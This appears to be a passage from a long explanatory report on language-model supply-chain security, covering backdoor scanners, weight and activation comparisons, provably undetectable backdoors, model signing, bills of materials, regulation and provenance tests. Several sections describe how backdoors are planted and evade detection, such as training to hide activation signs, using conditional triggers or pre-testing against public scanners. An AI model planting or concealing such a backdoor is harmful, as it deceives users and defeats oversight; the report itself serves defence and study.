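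Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore partial triggers.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The scanner can search for candidates without knowledge of the planted behaviour, but to decide whether a candidate had changed a model's behaviour, the researchers used one measure for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that stole credentials might require a third measure.

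Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through a provider's service. The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response, and Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

An outside experiment suggests that the memorisation approach is much weaker for triggers that aren't fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. When the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have set it off. In Microsoft's tests with the fixed sentence, between 54 and 95 per cent of the generated texts contained the trigger, depending on the model. The Harry Potter experiment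 tested only the sampling step, on one model, but many of the backdoors described earlier also respond to a condition rather than a fixed phrase, such as the user's location or writing style.

### Comparing weights with a trusted copy

Engineers who have a trusted copy of the original model can look for a backdoor by subtracting its weights from the suspect model's. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, planted a backdoor in Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.78 billion parameters, by changing roughly 5,600 of its weights (about 0.0002 per cent). On all eight ordinary prompts tested, the altered model's most probable next token matched the original's. But the comparison exposed the edit, because one row of weights had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average row.

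The edit stood out because nothing else in the model had changed. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout a model, so Tanveer also compared three altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B with the original model.

| Change to the model | Largest outlier, in standard deviations | Blocks of weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | 14.08 | 196 |
| Fine-tuning on poisoned data | 14.64 | 196 |
| Direct edit that plants a backdoor | 20.43 | 3 |

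The method flagged all three. If it flagged the document-search assistant's fine-tuned model, the engineers could conclude only that somebody had changed the base model, which they already knew.

Tanveer also built a "blind" scanner that can work without a trusted copy or a known trigger. It tries rare and special tokens in typical conversations, looks for unusual internal activity and checks the output for actions such as running a program or downloading a file. It gives each model one of three verdicts.

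| | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner's strongest verdict was right every time and came with evidence an investigator could check, such as the token and the command it produced. But the scanner cleared none of the models, so a company that used it to approve downloads would have had to investigate all 17 clean ones by hand. Tanveer adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, some of which were repackaged versions of one another, so the results don't predict how well it would do on new ones.

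In a simplified version of Microsoft's memory test, the Llama model trained on poisoned data produced the planted sentence in 31 of 39 texts, but never the trigger. The directly edited Llama model produced neither, perhaps because it had no poisoned training examples to memorise. A different kind of edit did leak some material, so the test doesn't reliably distinguish data poisoning from direct editing.

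Weights can sometimes reveal a trigger directly. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight more models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each network, but other tokens scored higher overall, so the method had no reliable way to pick it out.

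### Watching the model's internal activity

Other researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates while processing an input. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can recognise that a model is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that did this in experimental backdoored models with an AUROC above 99 per cent. This means that, given one triggered and one ordinary input chosen at random, a probe would score the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. The probes worked even when their training examples did not contain the trigger.

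This kind of probe is more useful for monitoring a running product than for checking a download, because it detects a backdoor only when an input contains the trigger. Attackers can also train a model to hide the signs of a backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) found that detectors based on activations did well on a simple trigger, with an AUROC above 0.94 once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly, but did worse on a complex one. The study's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, detected every triggered input in a model designed to evade detectors that do.

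Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler features, can help explain how a backdoor works. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), they separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and a feature that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the model's response.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger may learn more by comparing a fine-tuned model's activations with those of its base model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) found that features built from these differences isolated a backdoor much better than features learned jointly from both models, though only in one model with 360 million parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the differences on the first few words of random text can reveal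 what a model was fine-tuned on. That test doesn't require the trigger, but it relies on the fine-tuning having a narrow subject. A few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset might leave a much fainter trace.

### Why rare backdoors produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if malicious models are rare. The Malspark scan described earlier found five malicious repositories among 3,273,389. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

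- false alarms: 3,273,384 × 0.001 = about 3,273
- flagged repositories: 3,273 + 5 = 3,278
- share of flagged repositories that are malicious: 5 ÷ 3,278 = 0.15 per cent

Checking every flagged repository at 15 minutes each would take about 820 hours and find five attacks. The scanner could wrongly flag only about one in 655,000 harmless repositories if half its flags were to be correct.

The count of five is a minimum, because Malspark did not check the weights for backdoors. If 5,000 repositories were malicious and the scanner flagged them all, it would flag about 8,268 in total, and 60 per cent of its flags would be correct. We can't tell how likely a flag is to be correct because nobody knows how many repositories are malicious.

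Current methods haven't shown a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 per cent. DITTO's rate was 0.7 per cent, on pickle files alone. To show a rate of 0.1 per cent or lower with the usual 95 per cent confidence, Microsoft's team would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm.

False alarms are a much bigger burden for a hub than for one company. A company that scans 20 models at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance of getting any false alarms, so it can investigate every flag. It should still not assume that a flagged model's publisher meant harm.

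### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

Let *h* be an honestly trained model and *h̃* a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every test *D* that a computer could run in a reasonable time,

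$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \approx 0$$

A result of 1 means that the test flags the model as backdoored. Under this condition, any feasible test flags backdoored and honest models equally often. The researchers proved this for different kinds of access, each time assuming that no computer can solve a particular mathematical problem in a reasonable time.

| What the tester can examine | Which models | What the proof assumes |
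|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | Any classifier | Nobody can forge a digital signature |
| Weights and training data | Models built on random Fourier features | A problem called continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Weights and training data | Random networks with one hidden layer | A problem called sparse PCA is hard |

In the first case, the model contains a hidden check for a valid digital signature in the input. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor would require forging a signature, so no feasible amount of testing with prompts would find one. The proof doesn't cover testers who can see the model's weights, and they might notice the check. In the other two cases, the company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data, but replaces the random numbers used in training with ones that only look random.

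These proofs don't rule out practical detection, because real models and attacks rarely meet their conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proofs for testers who can see the weights apply only to single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution. Language models have many layers, and training shapes their weights. A later proof covers language models, but it depends on a method of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

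But the gap is narrowing. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to networks with many layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor in modern networks that resisted the weight-based defences tested against it, though there is no full proof that it is undetectable.

Attackers who only poison training data can't get this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors planted only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. This helps after an incident, when investigators may have examples of the trigger at work. A buyer checking a new download usually has none, and the proof doesn't show that the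 buyer could detect the backdoor without them.

A defender can also reduce the risk without detecting a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the trainer prove that it followed the agreed method with truly random numbers, or adding random noise to every input to disrupt the attacker's small changes. The noise works only if the defender knows roughly how large those changes can be, and too much noise would make the model useless.

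### What a clean scan is worth

A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor by an amount that depends on what the scanner can detect. Let *p* be the probability before the scan, *d* the share of backdoors the scanner catches and *f* its false-alarm rate. After a clean result, the probability is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{clean scan}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. If the scanner catches 87.8 per cent of them and gives no false alarms, as in Microsoft's larger test, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to about 1 in 8,200. But if half the backdoors are of a kind it never finds, the probability falls only to about 1 in 1,800. The benefit may be even smaller in practice, because an attacker can run a public scanner before releasing a model and publish only a version that passes.

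A buyer can therefore draw only narrow conclusions from clean results. A clean file scan means the scanner found nothing it classifies as dangerous in the formats it can read. A clean trigger search makes a short, fixed trigger with an obvious effect less likely, but is weak evidence against a trigger that depends on the topic or the user's location. Both results apply only to the exact files scanned, so the document-search assistant's quantised file, chat template and adapter each need their own scan.

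## What do bills of materials and signatures record?

Publishers can provide three kinds of record that show who made a model, what it was made from and whether anyone has changed it since. Scanning the model can't establish these facts.

| Record | Question it answers | Answer for the assistant's fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | What is in it? | The base model and datasets, with their versions and licences |
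| Signature | Who published it, and has it changed since? | The research group, and a fingerprint of every file |
| Attestation | How did they make it? | The machine, code, settings and data behind the training run |

### The fields of a bill of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, names two widely used formats: SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Both began as formats for ordinary software and later gained fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 has an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile for data. CycloneDX lists models and datasets as types of component and can include a machine-readable model card for each model.

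| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | `AIPackage` | Component of type `machine-learning-model` |
| Dataset | `DatasetPackage` | Component of type `data` |
| Base model | `descendantOf` relationship | `ancestors`, under `pedigree` |
| Training data | `trainedOn` relationship | `datasets`, in the model card |
| Hash | `verifiedUsing` | `hashes` |
| Licence | `hasDeclaredLicense`, `hasConcludedLicense` | `licenses` |
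| Known limitations | `limitation` | `technicalLimitations`, in the model card |

The AI profile also has fields for training settings, test results, energy use and safety risks. The Dataset profile covers how people collected and cleaned the data, its known biases and any sensitive personal information. Most of these fields are optional. Both formats can record the licence a publisher declares separately from the one the list's author considers correct after checking, which is useful when the declared licence is wrong.

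The research group behind the assistant's fine-tuned model could publish the CycloneDX list below. The names and values are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "document-answers-8b",
      "version": "revision 3f9c...",
      "publisher": "Example Research Group",
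      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1e..." }],
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-base-8b",
          "version": "revision 71ad..."
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "questions" }, { "ref": "manuals" }]
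        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "questions",
      "name": "document-questions",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "CC-BY-SA-4.0" } }]
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "manuals",
      "name": "office-manuals",
      "licenses": [{ "license": { "name": "Unknown" } }]
    }
  ]
}
```

This list gives the base model's exact revision, so an engineer could discover that the base model was out of date. The engineer could also see that one dataset has share-alike terms although the model has a permissive licence. The list marks the other dataset's licence as unknown because CISA asks authors to state gaps explicitly. If the field were blank, a reader couldn't tell whether the author had looked.

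### How model signing works

Signing relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one byte of the file changes the string, and nobody can in practice construct a second file that produces the same string. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign a whole model repository, including its configuration files.

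1. The publisher's software calculates a hash *h_i* for each file *f_i*.
2. It writes all the hashes into a list called a manifest, *m*.
3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key *sk*, which produces the signature *σ* = Sign(*sk*, *m*), and saves this in a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files *f′_i*. It accepts them only if

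$$\text{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad H(f'_i) = h_i \text{ for every } i$$

Here *pk* is the publisher's public key and *H* is the hash function. If an intruder changed the chat template after signing, its hash would no longer match the one in the manifest, and if the intruder changed the manifest as well, signature verification would fail.

The Sigstore service lets publishers sign without having to look after a long-term key. A publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate that links a signing key to that account. Sigstore also records each identity and signature in a public log, according to *Sentry* (2025), a study of signing for models and datasets.

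Users still need to know whose signature to expect. The account that imitated OpenAI's release in May 2026 could have signed its repository with a signature valid for that account. A bare hash has a similar weakness. *Caleta* (2026) points out that the value of comparing hashes depends on how the user obtained the expected hash. If it comes from the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

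A signature also protects only the files in the manifest. Arif and colleagues found that publishers often sign the weights but leave out wrapper code, templates and settings, where their two-file attack operates. Signing the complete release and checking the signature whenever the model runs would stop an outsider from adding the attack later.

### A signed backdoor

A signature can't show that a model is safe, because publishers can sign whatever they make. If the research group had trained a backdoor into its model, the signature would confirm only that the weights came from the group. The Mir2k account, which added malicious templates to its own models in November 2026, could have signed them again after the change.

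Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a laboratory usually signs its full-precision weights, but many people run a quantised file made by somebody else. The volunteer who quantised the assistant's model could sign the quantised file too, but the two signatures would not show that it was faithfully converted from the laboratory's weights, and a dishonest volunteer could sign a tampered file just as easily.

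### Attestations and rebuilding

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file. SLSA is the best-known framework for software attestations. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), SLSA build records list the builder, build instructions, settings and dependency hashes. An attestation for LiteLLM could therefore have shown that the Trivy scanner ran during the build.

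Other people can check a statement about how ordinary software was built by repeating the build and comparing the hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this fails for trained models because repeating the training produces different weights. A matching hash confirms that the user has the right file, but not that the described training produced it. Cesarano and Monperrus also argue that SLSA and the related in-toto format can't represent a model's lineage, which may include several parent models from different organisations.

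Some tools record training as it happens. Erfan and colleagues mention AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials during training, and AICert, which uses special hardware to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. The hardware signs a record of what it ran, so nobody has to repeat the training to verify that record. The hardware would sign it even if the training data were poisoned.

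Quantisation is more like an ordinary software build, because the same program on the same machine gives the same result each time. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild a file exactly and check it. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, but only 19 model cards named the release of the quantisation software, and none named the compiler or the type of processor.

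These details matter because they can affect rounding. A processor can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in two steps and round twice, or in one step and round once. The small difference sometimes changes how the software scales a block of weights, which changes the stored file. If a rebuilt file doesn't match the original, the cause may therefore be tampering or just a different computer.

The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four well-documented repositories.

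| Information used | Exact matches on an Intel-type processor |
|---|---|
| The model card and published files | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus the rounding setting and the precision of each block of weights | 7 of 8 |

On an ARM processor, the extra information gave five matches. All four repositories came from one publisher, so the results may not be typical, but they suggest that publishers could make many files checkable by recording a few more details. Turning off one-step rounding made the two types of processor agree in most tests, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model checked. Publishers would also have to supply their calibration file, a set of statistics about which weights matter most. A calibration file recalculated from the same text matched none of the original's 186 sets of values exactly, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights.

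The figure of zero out of 198 is based only on recorded information. Someone could have rebuilt at least three of the files by guessing the missing settings. Even an exact rebuild checks only the conversion, so if the research group had planted a backdoor that appears after quantisation, the rebuild would reproduce it.

### How many models are signed?

An early count found very little signing on Hugging Face. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed changes in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. Only two verified organisations had signed changes. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found valid signatures on 9.65 per cent of the changes that users pushed to a sample of software projects on GitHub. The first figure is a share of repositories and the second is a share of changes, but signing was rare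 on both sites.

The 2023 figure predates the current standard. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). NVIDIA now signs every model that it hosts in its NGC catalogue. Google has tested automatic signing on Kaggle. The prototype, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), signs each upload with the uploader's account identity and shows users whether the signature is valid. Publishers don't have to do anything, but the system relies on the hub to verify their identities. An intruder who controlled the hub might therefore be able to sign models in other people's names, though the public log would keep a record of those signatures.

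Signatures protect users only if somebody checks them. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that run models still have to set up the check by hand. Red Hat supplies a tool that adds the check automatically, but only for jobs that engineers have labelled.

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which covered Hugging Face, suggests that registries can improve signing. Compulsory signing increased the number of signatures, and better tools increased the share that were valid. At the time, Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own "verified" marker.

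### How complete and accurate are generated lists?

Few publishers write a bill of materials by hand, so tools generate one from the model's repository. Erfan and colleagues ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool scores each bill of materials out of 100 for completeness, and the average score was 54.31.

| Category | Points available | Average points |
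|---|---|---|
| Required structure | 20 | 20.0 |
| General metadata | 20 | 8.0 |
| Name, version, licence and similar | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 5.9 |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 6.8 |

The averages add up to about 57, and the tool then deducts points if too many important fields are missing. No list scored below 46.6, largely because the tool can fill in the structure, name and web links without the publisher's help. The model card score better reflects what publishers disclosed. Licences appeared in 73.14 per cent of the lists, known limitations in 16.74 per cent and safety risks in 9.76 per cent.

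These figures measure whether a field has content, not whether the content is correct or useful. Nearly every list had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text. The generator also causes some of the gaps. Intended use was missing from every list, although Hugging Face's model card template has a section for it, so the generator probably doesn't read that section.

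There is much less evidence on accuracy. *AIGen* (2026) tests a tool that monitors a training run and uses a small language model to write the SPDX fields. The tool's developers rated 59 per cent of the 124 fields across eight open-source projects as perfect and 32 per cent as good. The rest had serious gaps or errors, and the language model occasionally invented information. The sample is small, and the tool had access to the training code, which someone who only downloads a model usually doesn't have.

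Lists for ordinary software aren't reliably accurate either. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies comparing generated lists with a product's actual components found errors. Other studies found that different tools produced different lists for the same project.

### Who answers for a false entry?

Critics can fairly object that a generated list only copies the publisher's unverified claims into a more official-looking format. Few models on the hub declare their training data, and a generator can't list undeclared datasets. CISA's minimum elements don't cover accuracy or completeness. Its guidance includes a signature for the list, but this confirms only who wrote it and that nobody has altered it.

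Supporters reply that a false declaration at least makes someone responsible. If the research group signed a list naming two datasets and a third was later discovered, a customer could cite the dated list in a dispute. A company can also require an accurate list by contract.

This reply is convincing when the publisher is a known business and signs the list itself, but much weaker for most models on a public hub. Researchers generated the 97,940 lists above, so no publisher had vouched for them. A volunteer with an anonymous account may be impossible to find or sue, and a Sigstore signature proves only that the signer controlled a particular account. For such models, a list gives engineers a lead to check but little legal protection.

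### Legal duties and official guidance

As of December 2026, no law in the EU or the US requires a complete bill of materials for every AI model.

| Rules or guidance | Who they cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Providers of those models | In application since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
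| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | Bill of materials required from 11 December 2027 |
| G7 minimum elements for AI | Any organisation | Voluntary, published 12 May 2026 |
| CISA minimum elements | Any organisation | Voluntary, published 29 July 2026 |

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on their models and publish a summary of the training content. It doesn't require SPDX or CycloneDX. Providers of models under free and open-source licences are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines, people who fine-tune a model normally take on these duties only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The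 research group and the volunteer in the assistant's chain would probably have no duties to the company under these rules.

Early evidence doesn't suggest that European commitments have made training data more transparent. *MÖVE* (2026) scored the public documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories' models scored 45.1 per cent on training and data, and the others scored 51.2 per cent. The other group included more models with public weights, which may explain the difference. Providers can also meet some of their duties by giving documents to authorities or customers, and a score based on public information would miss those documents.

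The Cyber Resilience Act requires a machine-readable bill of materials covering at least a product's top-level dependencies, but manufacturers don't have to publish it. If a manufacturer sold the document-search assistant, a list of only top-level dependencies could name the quantised file and omit the base model and its training data. It is also unclear whether model weights count as a software component under the Act.

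The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance (2026) covers AI in more detail. It groups the recommended information into seven clusters, including 13 elements for each model and 10 for each dataset. These elements cover hashes, licences, training methods and the origin of the data. The model's description should name the base model, and the list's dependency field can also record that one component derives from another. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis notes that following this voluntary guidance could help companies meet some of their obligations under the AI Act.

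CISA's July guidance applies to all software, including AI, but adds no fields specific to AI. It now also calls for a hash, a licence and the author's signature. It recommends listing copied code as a dependency, which would have linked SGLang's vulnerable file to vLLM. But authors may leave out files that aren't code, so a bill of materials for the assistant could follow the guidance and still omit the assistant's training datasets.

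## How can a model's origin be established without reliable records?

If a publisher leaves out a model's parent or names the wrong one, investigators can look for evidence in the model itself. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly, so anyone with both models' files can check whether the weights are similar. If a model is available only through an interface, investigators have to compare its answers with the parent's or look for a mark that the parent's maker planted in the parent.

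### Why unrelated models have different weights

Repeating the same training produces different weights, largely because each run starts from different random numbers.

The order of the hidden units within a network's layers is also arbitrary. Each layer contains thousands of these units, which respond to different patterns in the input. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so nothing in training makes unit 1 play the same role in two separately trained networks. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units in place, so unit 1 of a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 1 of its parent.

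### A weight comparison in full

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this difference. If *θ₁* and *θ₂* are the weights of the two models, the null hypothesis is that they are statistically independent:

$$H_0: \theta_1 \perp \theta_2$$

This holds if the models started from separate random numbers, even if their makers used the same training data. The software tests one layer at a time.

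1. It compares the incoming weights of every hidden unit in one model with those of every unit in the other. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones.
2. It pairs the units one to one, making the total similarity as high as possible.
3. It checks whether partners sit at the same positions. If *h* is the number of units and *d_i* is the difference in position between unit *i* and its partner, Spearman's rank correlation is

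$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

4. It works out how often a random pairing would give a correlation at least this high. That share is the p-value.

The table applies these steps to an invented layer with six units, which has 720 possible pairings.

| Second model | Partners of units 1 to 6 | Sum of *d*² | *r* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the first | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 0.94 | 6 ÷ 720 = 0.008 |
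| Trained separately | 3, 5, 1, 6, 2, 4 | 34 | 0.03 | 360 ÷ 720 = 0.5 |

Only six pairings score as well as the first row: the perfect one and the five that swap a single pair of neighbours. Real layers have too many units for counting, so the software uses a standard formula for the p-value. It then combines the p-values *p_l* from all *L* layers by calculating

$$X = -2\sum_{l=1}^{L} \ln p_l$$

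and comparing *X* with a chi-squared distribution with 2*L* degrees of freedom. Two layers that each had a p-value of 0.008 would give a combined value of about 0.0007.

That figure means independent models would look this similar about seven times in 10,000. It isn't the probability that an accused developer is innocent. An investigator who compared one model with 1,000 unrelated ones would have about an even chance of finding at least one this similar.

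### How well weight comparison works

Zhu's team tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design as Llama-7B. It gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. Comparisons of Llama 2 with four unrelated models gave p-values from 0.16 to 0.60. The test still linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2 itself.

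The researchers also trained two models of the same design on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the examples. At the four checkpoints they tested, the p-values were between 0.64 and 0.82, so similar training did not produce a false match. They followed these models for only 18 billion tokens but found little difference between early and late checkpoints.

The basic test can't distinguish a parent from a child, or either from a sibling. It also fails if someone reorders the hidden units or changes their number. A second version pairs the two models' units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that must be in the same order for the layer to work, and checks whether the pairings agree. The researchers used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. It still worked on a fine-tuned model after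 they retrained any one of its 32 main processing layers from scratch. This version doesn't give exact p-values, although its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much as p-values should be.

To tell close relatives apart, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) combines the overall strength of patterns in the weights, which helps to separate model families, with their directions, which help to separate models within a family.

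Testing a model's origin no longer requires downloading the whole model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, always from the same positions, and compares this sample with samples from known models. On 13 models with documented parents, it identified every parent. It gave no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.8 per cent. The developers chose the test models themselves and left two difficult kinds out of the score. One was a model made by adding layers to its parent, and the tool reported no match for it.

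Such a tool could probably identify the document-search assistant's base model even if the volunteer had left it out of the description. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. But rounding to 4 bits can change weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the engineers might not be able to tell whether the volunteer had quantised the base model or the research group's version.

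### Huawei, Alibaba and a correlation of 0.927

Similarity between models is harder to interpret without an exact test. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI suggested that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, but Huawei denied it.

The group had measured how widely the attention weights, which help a model relate words to one another, varied within each layer. This gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last, and the two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, unrelated models in the group's analysis typically scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and derived models above 0.9. The group's repository later went offline, and no neutral party could repeat the calculation while the dispute was in the news.

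The score is well outside the usual range for unrelated models, and the measure can still work after much further training. However, it reduces each large block of weights to a single number, so two companies that used similar designs and training methods might get similar curves without copying anything. The range for unrelated models also depends on which pairs the group chose, and anyone who compares enough pairs will eventually find a high score.

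A correlation of 0.927 was therefore a good reason to investigate, but it did not prove copying. A unit-by-unit comparison would have been stronger evidence. The two models have different designs, which rules out the basic test from Zhu's team but not necessarily the second version. Huawei could also have supported its case by publishing training records, such as early checkpoints that showed the model developing from random weights.

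### Merged models and family trees

A merged model has several parents, and weight samples can sometimes reveal how much each contributed. If *y* is a sample from the merged model, *x₀* is the same sample from the shared base model and *x_i* is the sample from parent *i*, then

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

The software searches for the shares *β_i* that fit best. Subtracting the base matters because parents fine-tuned from the same base are almost identical and can be distinguished only by their differences from it.

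The makers of Monarch-7B had published its recipe, so Bin Adil and Aamir could check their answer.

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Recovered share | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 |

Despite this accuracy, the tool labelled the case ambiguous. Two of the parents had changed the base in nearly the same way, and the merging method had added random variation, so the fit alone was not good enough to rule out an ordinary fine-tune. The tool also needs the true parents to be on its list of candidates. When the researchers left out the true parent of a related model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

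Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole family trees of models in two projects, MoTHer and Model Atlas, using distances between weights and assumptions about how families usually branch. Bin Adil and Aamir report that the Model Atlas team had to inspect the largest groups of models by hand to fill in missing information, and that neither project solved the problem of undocumented merges and distillation.

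Bin Adil and Aamir's tree covers 55 models, with 116 links found in 475 comparisons. Their tool samples a model in about two minutes, so one computer would need 11 years to sample the roughly 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. Many computers could share that work, but there would then be more than four trillion pairs to compare. Building a tree of the whole hub would require narrowing the candidates first, for example by using the parents that publishers declare.

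### When only the answers are available

Outsiders can't compare weights if a company offers its model only through an interface. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares answers instead. The test gives the suspect model and a possible parent the same random prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It then does the same with control models known not to be the parent.

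Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and with the most similar control on 1,350. If the suspect were no closer to the possible parent than to that control, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 20,000 tries. The method reports a parent only if the difference is significant for every control after correcting for multiple comparisons.

The researchers tested this on two collections totaling more than 600 models. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent the test found.

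| Prompts | Models with 1 to 4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Models with under 1 billion: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

Using more prompts identified more of the derived models but also produced more false accusations. With enough prompts, the test can detect small similarities that come from shared training data rather than descent. Precision also fell below 10 per cent on the smaller and more varied models when the test used only four random controls.

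A low p-value in this test shows that two models give similar answers, which is weaker evidence of copying than matching weights would be. For example, Zhu's team found that two independently trained models gave answers closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama did, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2.

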